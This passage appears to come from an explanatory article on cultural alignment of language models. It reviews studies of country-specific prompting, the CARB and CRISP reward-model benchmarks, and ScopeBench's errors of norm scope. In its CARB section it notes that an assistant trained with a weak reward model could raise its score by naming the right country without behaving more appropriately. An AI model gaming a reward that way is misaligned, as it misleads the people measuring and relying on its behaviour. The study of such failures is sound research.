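Seven of the eight models moved closer to the country named in the prompt when distances were totaled across all six countries. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 to 792, while Llama 3.1 moved further away from five of the six countries. When the prompt named France, every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. None came close to China, although a Chinese company made two of them.

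The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), asking a model to forecast how people in a country would answer brought its responses closer to real survey answers more consistently than telling it where the user lives or giving it a persona from that country. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a country generally helps, but the gain varies by model and country.

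All three studies measure agreement with survey answers, not with judgements of posts or replies. Naming the country did not help GPT-4 match that country's labels on the hate-speech posts in CREHate. A prompt adds c to the input but supplies no new labels, so the model must rely on what its training data contained about the country's norms. That material may describe a stereotype or the views of outsiders.

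### Larger gains on synthetic judgements

Some studies report larger improvements, but on tests in which language models wrote the replies or supplied the judgements. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with its own language. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%. Models did best on safety and worst on questions about values, which were taken from the World Values Survey.

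Language models wrote all the replies in CARB, using a reference text about the relevant culture for the right answer and a deliberately mismatched text for the wrong answers. Three people checked 200 sets per culture and mostly agreed with the intended answers. CARB therefore tests whether a reward model can recognise a reply based on the right cultural information, but it doesn't measure how often people from that culture would choose that reply.

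Zhang and colleagues also altered some replies to find out what the scores depend on. The best reward models' scores changed a lot when a reply's cultural content changed, but little when only its wording or language did. Weaker models showed the reverse pattern, so an assistant trained with one of them could raise its score by mentioning the right country without behaving more appropriately.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to write out cultural criteria before judging. Its CARB score rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. An existing method retrained in a comparable way reached 75.5%, so most of the gain probably came from the training data rather than the criteria.

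In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) also used synthetic judgements for training. They collected 1,636 norms from existing datasets and had language models turn them into social situations, set in 19 cultures, that didn't state the norm. An automatic evaluator scored several replies to each situation, and the researchers trained a reward model on comparisons derived from these scores. They then used the reward model to pick the best of 16 replies to each of 222 test situations. The chosen replies averaged 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for random choice and 3.83 for the best general-purpose reward model, which was over 17 times larger.

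In one case, a colleague receives a farewell gift at a German workplace. CRISP's reward model preferred a reply that advised opening the gift in front of everyone, as the norm there requires. General reward models preferred a polite reply that advised waiting until later.

GPT-5.6 Sol was given the relevant norm when it scored the test replies, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports using it to check whether a reply follows a stated norm, but does not show whether the norm is accurate or how many people in the culture hold it. CRISP's gain is evidence that a small model can learn to apply a list of norms to new situations. The gains on PRISM's human ratings were smaller, but they are more useful to a developer who needs to know about real users.

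### Country is a poor guide to an individual

Even a perfectly measured country norm doesn't match what many people in that country prefer. In the example with formal and casual replies, 18% of users still get the reply they like less when each group gets its favourite, because members of a group disagree. The result is worse if the assistant has to guess the group. If it guesses correctly 70% of the time, perhaps from the user's location, and always acts on the guess, only 63% of users get the reply they prefer, compared with 66% if everyone got the casual reply. An assistant that accounted for how often its guess is wrong would therefore give everyone the casual reply here.

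A person can also know the local norm without sharing it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asks separately what someone would personally do in a situation and what most people would consider appropriate. An assistant helping a visitor behave at a business dinner needs the second answer. If the user asks for help with their own wedding, their wishes matter more, and asking about them is more reliable than inferring them from the user's country.

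For matters of taste and etiquette, the norm in the user's country is a reasonable default if the user can see it and change it. It is harder to justify when someone else bears the consequences. For example, a reader who accepts insults about a minority may want them left up, but the platform's decision also affects the people insulted.

### Local norms and universal protections

P(Y|X,c) describes how a group judges something, but it does not determine whether a model should follow that judgment. Suppose most people in a country think a wife should stay with a violent husband, and a woman there asks an assistant for advice on leaving. A reward model that had learned the country's norm perfectly would favour telling her to stay. The assistant should not base its reply on majority opinion, which the woman may not share.

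*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two model errors. Scope inflation treats a local norm as binding on everyone, as when an assistant applies one country's table manners to the whole world. Scope deflation treats a universal norm as a local custom, as when an assistant describes the ban on torture as a matter of culture. The benchmark has 2,348 local norms from 49 countries and 975 norms that it classifies as universal.

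Which error is more common depends on the form of the question. When 21 models had to label each norm as universal or specific, they inflated at most 8% of local norms but deflated between 0.2% and 70% of universal ones. When the researchers asked separately whether a norm was specifically tied to each of four countries, inflation reached 33% and deflation stayed below 2%.

Some of that 33% may not be error. The researchers count inflation whenever a model links a norm to any country other than its recorded source, but neighbouring countries often share customs. For example, the benchmark lists the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as Chinese, but Japan has the same rule, also because the practice is associated with funerals. All 21 models made these apparent errors more often for countries in the same region, as one would expect if some of their answers were correct.

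In another test, models had to assess statements that misstated how widely a norm applies. They accepted or worsened 44% to 87% of the statements that presented a universal norm as local, compared with 2% to 17% of those that presented a local norm as universal. How well a model had labelled the norms did not predict its performance on this test. GPT-5.5 both wrote the statements and judged the responses. Judges from other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order on a sample, but that check still used GPT-5.5's statements. Failing to correct a false description is also less serious than helping someone violate a protection.

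These results support keeping some protections fixed whatever context the user supplies. A model that adapts easily to a stated culture might otherwise drop a protection because a user calls it foreign. People who disagree with their country's majority, or whom the majority mistreats, would lose the most.

The opposing worry is that the source population's norm can be labeled "universal", as when Meta applied an English reading of "shaheed" to every language. Only 176 of the 975 universal norms in ScopeBench come from human-rights instruments, while 647 come from safety and ethics benchmarks, whose authors had norms of their own. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about where the boundary lies.

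The case for a fixed rule is strongest when the rule protects someone from serious harm and rests on commitments that many countries have made, as the ban on torture does. It is weak for humour, politeness and most swearing. Much of what moderators argue about falls between these, such as memes about transgender people, on which the American and Chinese panels in Multi3Hate usually disagreed. ScopeBench offers little guidance on such cases because it excludes the 1,022 candidate norms for which fewer than two of three annotators confirmed the proposed label.
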